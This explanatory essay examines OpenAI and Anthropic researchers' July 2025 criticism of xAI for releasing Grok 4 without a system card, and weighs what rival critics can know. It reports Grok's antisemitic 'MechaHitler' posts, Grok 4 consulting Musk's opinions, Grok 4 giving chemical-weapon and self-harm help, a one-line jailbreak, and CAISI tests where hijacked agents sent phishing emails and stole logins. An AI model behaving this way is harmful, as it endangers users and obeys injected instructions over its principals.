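# When AI Researchers Publicly Criticize a Rival Lab's Safety Practices

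## Safety reports, commitments and what counts as criticism by a rival

Researchers at companies that build advanced AI sometimes publicly criticize a competitor's safety practices. In the best-known case, in July 2025, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic faulted xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for releasing its model Grok 4 without safety documentation. Such critics understand the work they are criticizing, but they are paid by firms that compete with the target for customers, staff and investment, so outsiders cannot simply take their word. Judging such a complaint requires knowing what AI companies publish about their models and what they had promised to publish.

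### What developers test and what they publish

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI qualify. The category has no sharp boundary, which matters because companies have promised safety reports only for frontier models and have kept some freedom to decide which of their models count as frontier.

Frontier developers usually publish a system card with a major release, reporting how they tested the model for safety and what they found. Google and Meta call this a "model card". *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes the usual contents as performance figures, limitations and the model's potential dangers. Similarly, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that it aims to give "essential information" on known limitations, safety performance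 and mitigations, the measures a developer takes to reduce a risk.

Outsiders value these reports because they have few other ways to learn what happened before release. A user can find out in an afternoon that a chatbot gives offensive answers, but she cannot easily find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the company checked. Still, a system card is the company's account of itself, and the company picks the tests, decides how much detail to print, and can change which dangers it considers. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that in April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people into harmful acts or false beliefs, from the risks it would assess before a release.

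For severe risks, the relevant part of a system card is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help with serious harm, such as building weapons or attacking computer systems. Testers set the model tasks that stand in for steps of a harmful project, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and score how far it gets. They may also test whether the model can copy itself or help to run an influence campaign. A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment to measure how much access to the model increases people's ability to cause harm. A low score on the model's tasks may mean that the model lacks the skill, that it has the skill but refuses to use it, or that the testers didn't try hard enough to draw it out. Testing a version without safeguards removes some of that doubt.

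The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published its *AI Safety Index* (2025) in the same month that Grok 4 came out. Outside experts graded seven AI companies for the index, and only three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The phrase "industry standard" is therefore somewhat overstated. One of the institute's reviewers found fault even with these three, complaining that developers usually leave out the reasoning that connects a given test to a given risk. The count covers only what companies report, so a developer that tested thoroughly without disclosing it would look much the same as one that did not test at all.

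Safety culture is harder to assess. It means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk when nobody outside is checking, such as whether a worried engineer can delay a launch. Outsiders see little of it directly. The Future of Life Institute looks at whistleblowing policies and at how companies have treated staff who raised concerns, which is a sensible but indirect measure.

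Critics can therefore make two kinds of claim. A checkable claim, such as that a company released a model without a system card, is one that outsiders can confirm or refute from public documents or by using the product. A culture claim is about a company's internal priorities or attitudes, such as that it does not take safety seriously, and outsiders can only infer whether it is true. Critics often make both claims in the same sentence, which makes it easy to mistake proof of the checkable claim for proof of the culture claim.

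### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In mid-2025, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had a law requiring frontier developers to publish any of this. People expected them to do so largely because of two sets of promises.

The Biden administration announced the first on 21 July 2023. Seven companies signed at the outset, according to Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others followed, but xAI did not publicly join. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items, and two of them bear directly on system cards. In the first, companies agree to red-teaming, which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and to cover biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks as well as self-replication. In the sixth, they agree to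 "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include:

- the safety evaluations the company ran, including those for dangerous capabilities so far as it can responsibly disclose them;
- significant limitations in performance that affect where people should use the model;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing of whether the model was fit to deploy.

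That is close to a table of contents for a system card. The weak point is the phrase "within scope". The commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and their examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers nearly every later flagship. If the frontier moves, a company has to publish a report only when it releases a model stronger than everything already on the market, so a company that comes second with each release would never have to publish one. The sixth item also sets no deadline.

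The second set of promises came out of an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government announced that it and the Republic of Korea had secured the agreement of 16 companies, this time including xAI. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the official text. The companies agree to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. They also agree to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and to assess whether their models have crossed them. In the extreme, they agree not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

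The Seoul text's commitments on publication are broader and vaguer than the White House ones. Companies promise to publicly report capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. They also promise to be public about how they carry out the other commitments, including risk assessments, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. And they promise to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing their models, if at all. The text doesn't use the term "system card", and again it sets no deadline. A company could argue that a short page of capabilities and caveats, posted some weeks after launch, meets the wording, but it would have a much harder time arguing that publishing nothing does.

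Neither set of promises was enforceable. Both texts call the commitments voluntary, and the White House presented its own as a first step towards binding obligations. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* noted at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Seoul signatories agreed to build internal accountability, which amounts to supervising themselves. A developer that broke its word therefore risked little more than embarrassment, and only if somebody noticed and criticized it publicly.

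Part of this has since become law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that a system card can serve as the report. A large developer that fails to publish faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Federal efforts to override state AI laws have not so far produced a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has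 required makers of new general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, though mostly for regulators and for firms that build on the models.

### Late and missing reports before July 2025

In the spring of 2025, companies that had signed both sets of promises were already interpreting them loosely. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March as a "preview", without a system card, and advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google breaks its promises*, an item in the newsletter Transformer published within days, contrasted the missing system card with the practice of Anthropic, OpenAI "and even Meta", and called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory.

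On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still released none. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the model almost certainly fell within the scope of the White House commitments. Google had boasted about the model's benchmark results, which makes that judgment difficult to dispute on any reading of the scope clause.

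The card appeared about three weeks after the launch and ran to six pages. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He gave two possible explanations for the delay and the thin content. Google may have released the model before finishing its safety testing, and still not have finished. Or it may have finished, but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model reached all users. Bankston could not tell from outside whether the failure was one of safety or of disclosure. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said that a fuller report would follow, as it publishes one for each model family.

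That longer report came in late June, but criticism continued. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They objected to the delay, the lack of detail on external testing and Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had taken part. Google answered that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, was among those that had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5, but it gave no testing dates. The lawmakers also asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to publish its evaluations on a set timeline. Because the Seoul text had settled neither point, the charge that Google clearly breached its promise is weaker than the charge that it ignored the promise's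 evident purpose.

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". Its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which it released the same week with a safety report, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI's argument is reasonable if "frontier" means the most capable models at the time, which the White House text arguably allows, but it fails if the standard is fixed at the level of July 2023. Kahn and Nolan raised a more practical objection. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o had found certain risks that stayed below the company's threshold for withholding a model. OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so readers would want to know whether it had crossed that threshold, but OpenAI did not plan to publish the report that would have told them.

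Smaller cases included OpenAI's card for Deep Research, its research tool, which came out weeks after the product, and Meta's card for Llama 4, which experts criticised as short and thin on detail. By July 2025, the norm in practice was therefore to publish something about your best model at roughly the time you released it, a looser standard than the promises suggest. A company that published nothing about a flagship model would still stand out, but critics from OpenAI or Google who pointed this out would have to answer for their own lab's uneven record.

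### Four kinds of speaker

Rival criticism is a public statement by a current employee of one frontier developer that faults a competitor's safety conduct. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, made one when he called xAI's lack of safety reporting "reckless". The critics whom Fortune quoted on Gemini 2.5 Pro do not count, because they came from a think tank, a university and the British Parliament. Complaints about the speaker's own employer are also excluded, as are general complaints about the industry that name no one. A researcher in Marks's position knows what competent testing looks like, but he has normally seen no more of the rival's internal work than the public has, and his employer stands to gain if people believe the complaint.

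A chief executive who attacks a competitor is speaking for the company, so the remark probably reflects what the company wants people to believe. It is fairly weak evidence about the competitor unless it includes facts that others can check.

Former employees may have sat in the meetings where the company made its decisions, access that a rival's researcher lacks. But their knowledge goes out of date, some leave on bad terms, and others may be unable to speak freely. The Future of Life Institute recorded that OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after press reports had exposed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise the company. Silence from former staff therefore does not prove that they were content.

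Independent reviewers have no competing model to sell, and they can judge every company by the same standard, including the critic's employer. For its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute collected public documents and survey answers between 24 March and 24 June, sorted them under 33 indicators, and had a panel of six academics and policy specialists grade the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+. The institute has a point of view, since it openly aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A bigger limitation is that reviewers see only what companies publish or volunteer. Reviews are also slow to produce and can miss recent models. The panel finished scoring in early July, too soon to take account of Grok 4.

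Some people fit two of these descriptions. Researchers move between frontier developers, so a critic may once have worked for the company he is criticising. His statement is rival criticism because he now works for a competitor, but he may know things about his old employer that his new colleagues do not. His account deserves more weight on what he saw himself while working there.

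## The criticism of xAI over Grok 4 in July 2025

Marks and the other critics of xAI wrote in the middle of a scandal. Within about a week, an existing version of Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and xAI then launched a pair of animated companion characters. Only the missing system card is squarely about safety documentation, though the three events are easy to conflate.

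### From the antisemitic posts to the companions

Grok is the name of xAI's models and of a chatbot that replies publicly when users tag it on X, Musk's social network. Over the weekend of 4 July, Musk announced that his company had "improved @Grok significantly", according to *No, Grok, No* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. On 7 July xAI was in the news for changing the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message. xAI now instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

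The worst behaviour seems to have had a different cause. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction of the episode, says that at about 11 p.m. California time on 7 July an engineer accidentally deployed a shelved version of the prompt. The next day Grok praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust, wrote violent sexual posts about a real commentator and began calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, more than 16 hours later, still unaware of the error. All this came from the older model, and a system card for Grok 4 would not have prevented it.

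xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Users could have it immediately, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), and for $300 a month they could have a "heavy" version that sets several agents to work on the same problem. xAI's launch claims were about capability, and outsiders confirmed some of them. Scientific American reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent ranking service, placed Grok 4 narrowly first on its index, and that the ARC Prize Foundation had checked xAI's results on reasoning puzzles using data xAI had never seen. Mowshowitz, in *Grok 4 Various Things*, thought that the benchmarks flattered a merely "okay" model. Even so, xAI could hardly have borrowed the excuse OpenAI had used for GPT-4.1, that the model was not a frontier model, while calling it the world's smartest.

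xAI released the companions to paying subscribers early the next week. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* described the first two as Ani, a "possessive" anime girlfriend capable of sexually explicit behaviour, and Bad Rudy, a foul-mouthed red panda. xAI designed both to change as the subscriber built a "relationship" with them.

### The two researchers' posts

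Marks wrote first, on 13 July, four days after the release. That date comes from the post's identification number, in which X encodes the time of posting, as it appears in the link given by KnowTechie's *Top AI researchers warn against xAI's 'reckless' safety culture*. Noor Al-Sibai quotes the main passages in Futurism's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Marks wrote that xAI had launched Grok 4 "without any documentation of their safety testing", and that this was reckless and broke with the best practices of other major labs. He conceded that Google and OpenAI also "have issues", but wrote that they "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings", and that "xAI does not".

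Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to do safety research at OpenAI, criticized xAI in a thread that Mowshowitz's *AI #125* reproduces at length. He must have posted it between 14 and 16 July, since it mentions the companions and the press had picked it up by the 16th. Barak began by saying that he had not wanted to write about Grok's safety because he works at a competitor, but that "it's not about competition". He said he appreciated xAI's scientists and engineers and did not want Grok to fail, but he called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said "MechaHitler" was the smallest of the problems.

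Maxwell Zeff of TechCrunch reported the criticism on 16 July, and other outlets followed the next day, some with errors. Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn* (2025) attributed Marks's phrase about missing documentation to Barak, though it does not appear in the thread that Mowshowitz reproduces. Al-Sibai listed the Chinese company DeepSeek among the labs Barak had named as publishing model cards, but he had mentioned DeepSeek in a different comparison. These errors are small, but outsiders need to know exactly who made an accusation, and how strongly, to judge it.

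The two researchers made about ten separate claims between them.

| Claim | Critic | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| xAI published no system card and no evaluation results | Both | Checkable |
| Other frontier developers publish at least some evaluations | Both | Checkable |
| Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions before answering political questions | Marks | Checkable |
| Grok gives advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods | Barak | Checkable |
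| DeepSeek's R1 model resists harmful requests more than Grok does | Barak | Checkable, by testing both |
| Other labs assess safety before release and xAI does not | Marks | Partly checkable, partly inference |
| xAI may not have done any safety training | Barak | Inference |
| Companion mode tries to amplify emotional dependence | Barak | Inference about effects and intentions |
| Neglecting safety now will leave the industry unready for bigger risks | Barak | Inference about the future |
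| xAI acted recklessly or irresponsibly | Both | Judgement |

### What outsiders could confirm

The claim about documentation was correct. Nolan asked xAI whether Grok 4 had a system card or would get one, and the company did not reply. She added that xAI had also released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests, which makes it hard to attribute the omission to a rushed launch.

When Marks posted, Grok 4 had been out for only four days, and nobody outside xAI could have known whether its report was merely late, as Google's was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or would never come. But Marks's claim was about the launch, so a later report could not make it false.

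Barak wrote that every other frontier lab "at the very least publishes a model card with some evaluations", and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This accurately describes their usual practice but not every release, since OpenAI, his own employer, had declined to publish a card for GPT-4.1 three months earlier. Marks's version is more accurate because it includes a concession about Google and OpenAI. Neither version relies on the voluntary commitments, though xAI had signed those made in Seoul.

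Marks also said that Grok 4 was already showing worrying behaviour that xAI had not documented, such as searching for Musk's views before answering questions about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and other subjects. xAI soon confirmed these searches in a statement that Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 15 July. The company said it had found two faults in Grok 4. When users asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align with the company. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the previous week's jokes and based its answer on them.

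Even a careful team would probably have missed the surname problem, because it depended on a meme that was one day old when Grok 4 came out. The habit of consulting Musk was easier to detect because it did not depend on recent news. A tester who asked the model a few contested political questions with its search tool switched on would have had a good chance of seeing it. xAI's statement does not make clear whether the company missed the habit or saw it and did not mind.

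xAI's remedy was to rewrite the system prompt. One new line told Grok that its answers must come from "independent analysis" rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and xAI later added the words "even when asked". Changing a prompt is quick and cheap, but it leaves the underlying model as it was. xAI had already spent months adjusting Grok's prompts in this way, as 80,000 Hours recounts, and the antisemitic posts came out of that same process.

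xAI did publish the new prompts, which provided transparency of a different kind from a safety report, but the published record had gaps. Willison noticed that xAI blamed the antisemitic posts on a line that did not appear in the history of its published prompts.

### The guardrail test

Barak's claim about harmful advice was the most alarming one that an outsider could check, and a pseudonymous user had already done so. On 10 and 11 July the user tried a series of dangerous requests on Grok 4 and wrote up the results on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, as *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*. The requests covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, an illegal drug, extremist propaganda and self-harm. The tester avoided jailbreaks, which use wording or role-play to get round a model's restrictions, and mostly just asked, sometimes adding that the request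 was for educational purposes. Grok 4 complied in every case the post describes, often at length. In the visible summary of its reasoning, it frequently noted that the request was dangerous or illegal before going ahead.

The last detail suggests that Grok 4 could recognise a dangerous request but that nothing in its training reliably made it stop there. Barak's remark that it was "unclear if any safety training was done" is a fair inference from this behaviour. Safety training here means using examples and corrections to teach the model to decline such requests. But poor or narrow training could produce the same behaviour as none at all, and a company might also rely on classifiers, separate programs that screen messages for forbidden content, instead of the model's own refusals. In the discussion below the post, the tester said that xAI did intend classifiers to catch such requests but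 that they worked badly. By 15 July xAI had added some rudimentary keyword-based classifiers, but these stopped none of the methods in the post. The tester spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff and on 16 July reported no further improvement.

This test has important limits. One person ran it over two days and did not say how many times they tried each request, and xAI was changing the product while people argued about it. The tester did not try malicious code, child safety or advanced biological weapons. More importantly, the test measured whether Grok 4 was willing to answer, not whether its answers would have worked. The tester did not claim to have checked the instructions, and conceded that the nuclear ones were not very actionable. Because a willing model can still get the chemistry wrong, the test was no substitute for a dangerous-capability evaluation.

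The tester also ran no other company's model for comparison, so the post supports Barak's claim that Grok gave harmful advice much better than it supports his comparison with DeepSeek. He wrote that R1, DeepSeek's openly downloadable model, is easy to jailbreak but "at least sometimes requires jailbreak". That may well have been true, but showing it would have required giving both models the same requests, and Barak cited no such test.

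Barak's thread does not count as independent confirmation of the tester's account, because the subjects he listed (chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods) are all in the LessWrong post, and he does not say in his thread whether he tried the requests himself. Somewhat better corroboration came from Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker. Mowshowitz reports that Pliny found a one-line command that made the heavy version of Grok 4 drop its restrictions, apparently because the model searched the web for the command and found Pliny's own pages explaining it. xAI seems to have patched this quickly. Because Pliny used a jailbreak, his result does not show that plain requests would have worked, but it suggests that the safeguards at launch were weak.

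People also disagreed about how much these findings matter. One common reply was that people can find such information with a search engine, which has some merit for textbook chemistry but much less for a person in crisis who asks about suicide. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected more fundamentally that teaching a model to refuse ugly requests has almost nothing to do with whether a far more capable successor could escape human control, and that people who worry about such an escape should not confuse preventing it with protecting a brand. The tester largely agreed, and named easy access to self-harm instructions as the most serious finding.

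Barak's thread contains an answer to the objection. He argued that everyday safety and catastrophic risk exercise the same "muscle", because both require a company to evaluate its model, publish the results, research remedies and monitor the product after release. Another commenter argued similarly that Grok's description of a nerve agent mattered less for the recipe than as a sign of negligence inside xAI. This is plausible as a claim about organisations, since a company that misses simple failures gives outsiders little reason to trust it with subtle ones. But it is an argument from analogy, and neither Barak nor the commenter offered evidence that companies with well-behaved chatbots are better prepared for severe risks.

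### The companions and the charge of recklessness

Barak said that companion mode takes the worst existing problems of emotional dependence "and tries to amplify them". Any subscriber could see part of this. xAI had built a character, Ani, who acts possessive and grows closer to the user over time, and it is easy to see how a lonely person might become attached to her. Nobody had studied whether the companions actually made people more dependent, because the product was at most a few days old. By saying "tries", Barak also attributed an aim to xAI. The company's design choices are some evidence of that aim, but xAI may simply have wanted an entertaining product that people would pay for and not thought much about dependence. Mowshowitz, who was scathing about Ani, suggested money and attention as one motive and Musk's own tastes as another.

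"Reckless" and "completely irresponsible" are judgements that no document could prove or refute, but they rest on facts. In the passages that reporters quoted, Marks applied "reckless" to launching a model without documentation. Barak used "completely irresponsible" to describe how xAI had handled safety, and he backed it with a list of particulars. Neither man used the word "culture" in those passages, but KnowTechie and Storyboard18 both ran headlines saying that researchers had condemned xAI's "reckless" safety culture, which turned a complaint about a release into a claim about culture. Some commentators without a rival model to defend did make that larger claim. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, wrote that Grok 4 came with the most serious "cultural concerns" in the industry since ChatGPT's release.

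The writer Sarah Constantin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, distinguished between two explanations for a chatbot calling itself MechaHitler. Its makers may have been careless, or nobody may yet know how to stop such models from behaving in surprising ways. Both could be true, but since other companies' chatbots were not praising Hitler that week, carelessness at xAI probably explains a good deal.

Two incidents are more direct evidence about xAI's culture than the missing system card. After an earlier row over Grok's prompt, Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote a post, quoted by Willison, blaming an employee who had made a change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He meant this as a defence, but it amounts to an admission that one person could change a public chatbot's instructions without approval. On 7 July, if 80,000 Hours has the story right, a single engineer's mistake again reached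 the public, and the monitoring team that xAI was supposed to have working around the clock did not notice until the next morning. Both incidents are evidence of how xAI ran a chatbot, but they are little evidence of whether it tested Grok 4 for help with weapons.

### Hendrycks's denial

Dan Hendrycks contradicted the critics, writing on X that it was "false" that xAI had done no dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, and has been xAI's safety adviser since the company's early days, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. The summary of Nolan's article says xAI claimed to have run internal evaluations, but the only source in the text is Hendrycks, and xAI had not answered her questions.

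Neither Nolan nor Al-Sibai reports whose post Hendrycks was answering, but the statement he called false is stronger than anything in Barak's thread. Barak had said that there was no information about any dangerous-capability evaluations. If xAI ran such evaluations but published nothing about them, Barak and Hendrycks are both right.

Marks's claim is harder to judge because its wording is ambiguous. He said that Google and OpenAI do something to assess safety before release and document what they find, and that xAI does not. Strictly, this is true of a company that skips either step, so xAI's silence alone would justify it, but most readers would take it to mean that xAI does neither. Hendrycks's reply contradicts that reading but not the strict one. Marks himself seems to have allowed that some tests had taken place, since Nolan also quotes him as writing, "One wonders what evals they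 ran, whether they were done properly". He also wondered whether the results would have called for additional safeguards.

Hendrycks's reply, as reported, did not say which dangers xAI had tested for or whether it had finished testing before the release. His denial also did not rebut Marks's statements that xAI documented nothing and that this departed from what other labs usually do. It only partly weakens the charge that xAI was "reckless." Releasing a powerful model without testing it for dangers is worse than testing it and not publishing the results, so if Hendrycks was right, his reply removes one possible ground for the charge. But xAI could still be called reckless if its tests showed that Grok 4 would help with dangerous requests and it released the model with weak safeguards anyway.

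An adviser to xAI is better placed than an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic to know whether the company ran evaluations, and his standing in the field would suffer if he were caught saying something plainly false. But he also had a connection to the company to protect. xAI probably did run some tests, but his statement is not enough to judge how good they were. The LessWrong results do not count against this, because they show how the finished product behaved, not what xAI had measured beforehand.

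xAI could have ended the argument by publishing its results. Members of Congress pressed it from another direction that month. In their *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) they asked how the company guards against hate speech and how it tests its models before deployment, and requested written answers by 11 August. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the release.

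## What a competitor's researcher can know

Neither Marks nor Barak appears to have seen xAI's internal testing when he criticized the company in July 2025. Each could read what xAI published, use Grok 4, and compare both with what he knew from his own job. Others at rival firms sometimes know more, because their employer has tested the competitor's model or because they once worked for the competitor. How much a criticism proves depends on which of these sources the critic used and how much he or she inferred from them. A critic who sees that a report is missing makes one inference in concluding that the tests weren't done, and a second in concluding that the lab has a poor safety culture.

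### Public documents

A journalist can see that a system card is missing as easily as a rival's researcher can, but the researcher also knows how a card is produced. A team has to run the tests, managers have to decide whether the results are acceptable, and someone has to write everything up and get permission to publish it. A card may be missing because the company skipped the tests, started them too late, disliked the results, or never assigned anyone to write the report.

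From outside, all of these look the same, and the precedents from the spring of 2025 are reasons not to assume the worst. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late. OpenAI never published one for GPT-4.1, but a later report, OpenAI (2025), refers to jailbreak results for that model on the company's public "safety evaluations hub". So a company that publishes no card may still have done some testing. xAI had no comparable record of publishing safety results, though, so these precedents are only a loose guide to its case.

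A specialist also knows how much work tests take. When Marks wrote that other labs at least did "something", a lay reader could not tell whether he meant a day's work or a year's. Some figures come from the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated auditor, a version of Anthropic's model Claude that converses with another model and looks for prompts that make it behave badly. Each investigation took about a hundred turns and half an hour. Anthropic ran 50 of them on each model, or roughly 25 hours of running time per model. OpenAI found its own tests of Anthropic's models "overall straightforward to run".

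Both companies had already built their tools, so a company starting from nothing would pay more. But any company that can afford to train a leading model can afford this kind of test. Marks had reason to know that, because Anthropic did its share of the testing in June and early July, just before he wrote about Grok 4, and thanked him for his input in its report.

Other tests, such as human uplift trials, are slower because they need volunteers. A critic who knows how hard each test is to run can tell whether a company has left out a hard one or an easy one, and leaving out an easy one is more damning.

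If a safety test takes only a day, a company has no good excuse for not running it, but it is also quite likely that somebody there did run it and nobody published the result. The critic's expertise therefore supports "xAI could and should have tested Grok 4" much better than "xAI did not test Grok 4". It supports a conclusion about the company's culture only to the extent that secrecy counts as part of culture.

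### Using the released model

Anyone with a subscription can try dangerous requests on a chatbot, as the LessWrong user did with Grok 4. A professional can do this much better by giving the same requests to several models, repeating each one many times, and hiding the models' identities from whoever scores the answers. In its 2025 tests, Anthropic averaged its misuse scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude scored the conversations and could tell which model it was judging only in the rare cases where the model named itself.

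Tests like these show what a company shipped, which can support a criticism even if the critic doesn't know what the company did before release. If a model explains how to make nerve agents to anyone who asks, either nobody at the company tried asking, or somebody did and the company released the model anyway. An outsider can't tell which, but both reflect badly on the company. The argument is weaker when the failure requires an elaborate jailbreak, because a careful company could miss it.

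Users of a public product also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a classifier, because companies often put classifiers around their models. Models with open weights are easier to examine, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run the model directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, did this with DeepSeek's V4 model in April 2026, according to its parent agency, NIST. CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to make sure it had set the model up correctly. A rival could do the same, and would then know about as much as the government does about how the model behaves.

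Rivals, however, usually get access only after a model's release. The American and British safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 and gave the company their findings before the public launch, according to NIST. A competitor who buys access sees only the version the company chose to sell. Without knowing how earlier versions behaved or what the company fixed, the competitor can't infer much about the development process, even if the product behaves well.

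### Private tests and the claim about DeepSeek

Anthropic routinely runs safety evaluations on various AI models, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic CEO says DeepSeek was 'the worst'*. Outsiders hear about these private results only when the company chooses to mention them.

The best-known example is a chief executive's claim, included here for comparison with what researchers say. In an interview published by *ChinaTalk* on 5 February 2025 (Schneider, 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had recently become famous for its R1 model. He said that a DeepSeek model had generated rare information about biological weapons in one of Anthropic's tests. TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025) quotes him as calling its performance "the worst of basically any model we’d ever tested". He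 also said that it had no blocks at all against giving out such information.

Amodei did not publish the questions, answers, scores or list of models that had done better, and he did not specify which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested. Some of this secrecy is defensible, because a good set of questions about biological weapons is dangerous in itself and stops being a useful test once developers can train on it. But Anthropic could have published a table of scores without either risk. Without one, listeners could not tell whether other rivals had done nearly as badly. A company with many private results can mention the one that suits it and leave out the rest without saying anything false. This result suited Amodei, since the topics ChinaTalk lists for the same interview include how the United States should update its export controls in light of R1.

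CAISI published its own evaluation of DeepSeek that autumn. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists the American models as OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

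The differences in security were very large. One test concerned agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Testers planted malicious instructions in the agents' work, and NIST reports that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulations, agents that followed the instructions sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI tried jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for the American models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95 to 100% and 5 to 12%, perhaps because it counts different models or kinds of request.

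These results largely support Amodei's general point that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak. They don't establish his specific claim that its model was the worst Anthropic had ever tested, because CAISI compared it with only four American models. Hijacking and jailbreaking scores also don't measure how a model handles questions about biology. In 2026, CAISI found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American reference models but seemed potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

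One closer match comes from written answers that a witness gave after a House hearing in June 2025. The witness's organisation had assessed R1 and found that, compared with American models, it "rarely refused" questions related to dangerous national-security issues (U.S. Congress, 2025), which is a milder claim than "no blocks". The answers also use Anthropic's Claude models for comparison, so they may rest on Anthropic's own testing and can't safely be counted as independent support.

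CAISI has interests of its own. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to its report by declaring that "American AI dominates", and the evaluation covered much more than safety. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported findings that GPT-5-mini matched the best DeepSeek model at 35% lower average cost, and that DeepSeek's models echoed Chinese Communist Party narratives more often. But CAISI named the models, gave figures, and used downloadable weights and publicly known jailbreaks, so another laboratory could repeat much of the work, which is impossible with a test known only from a podcast.

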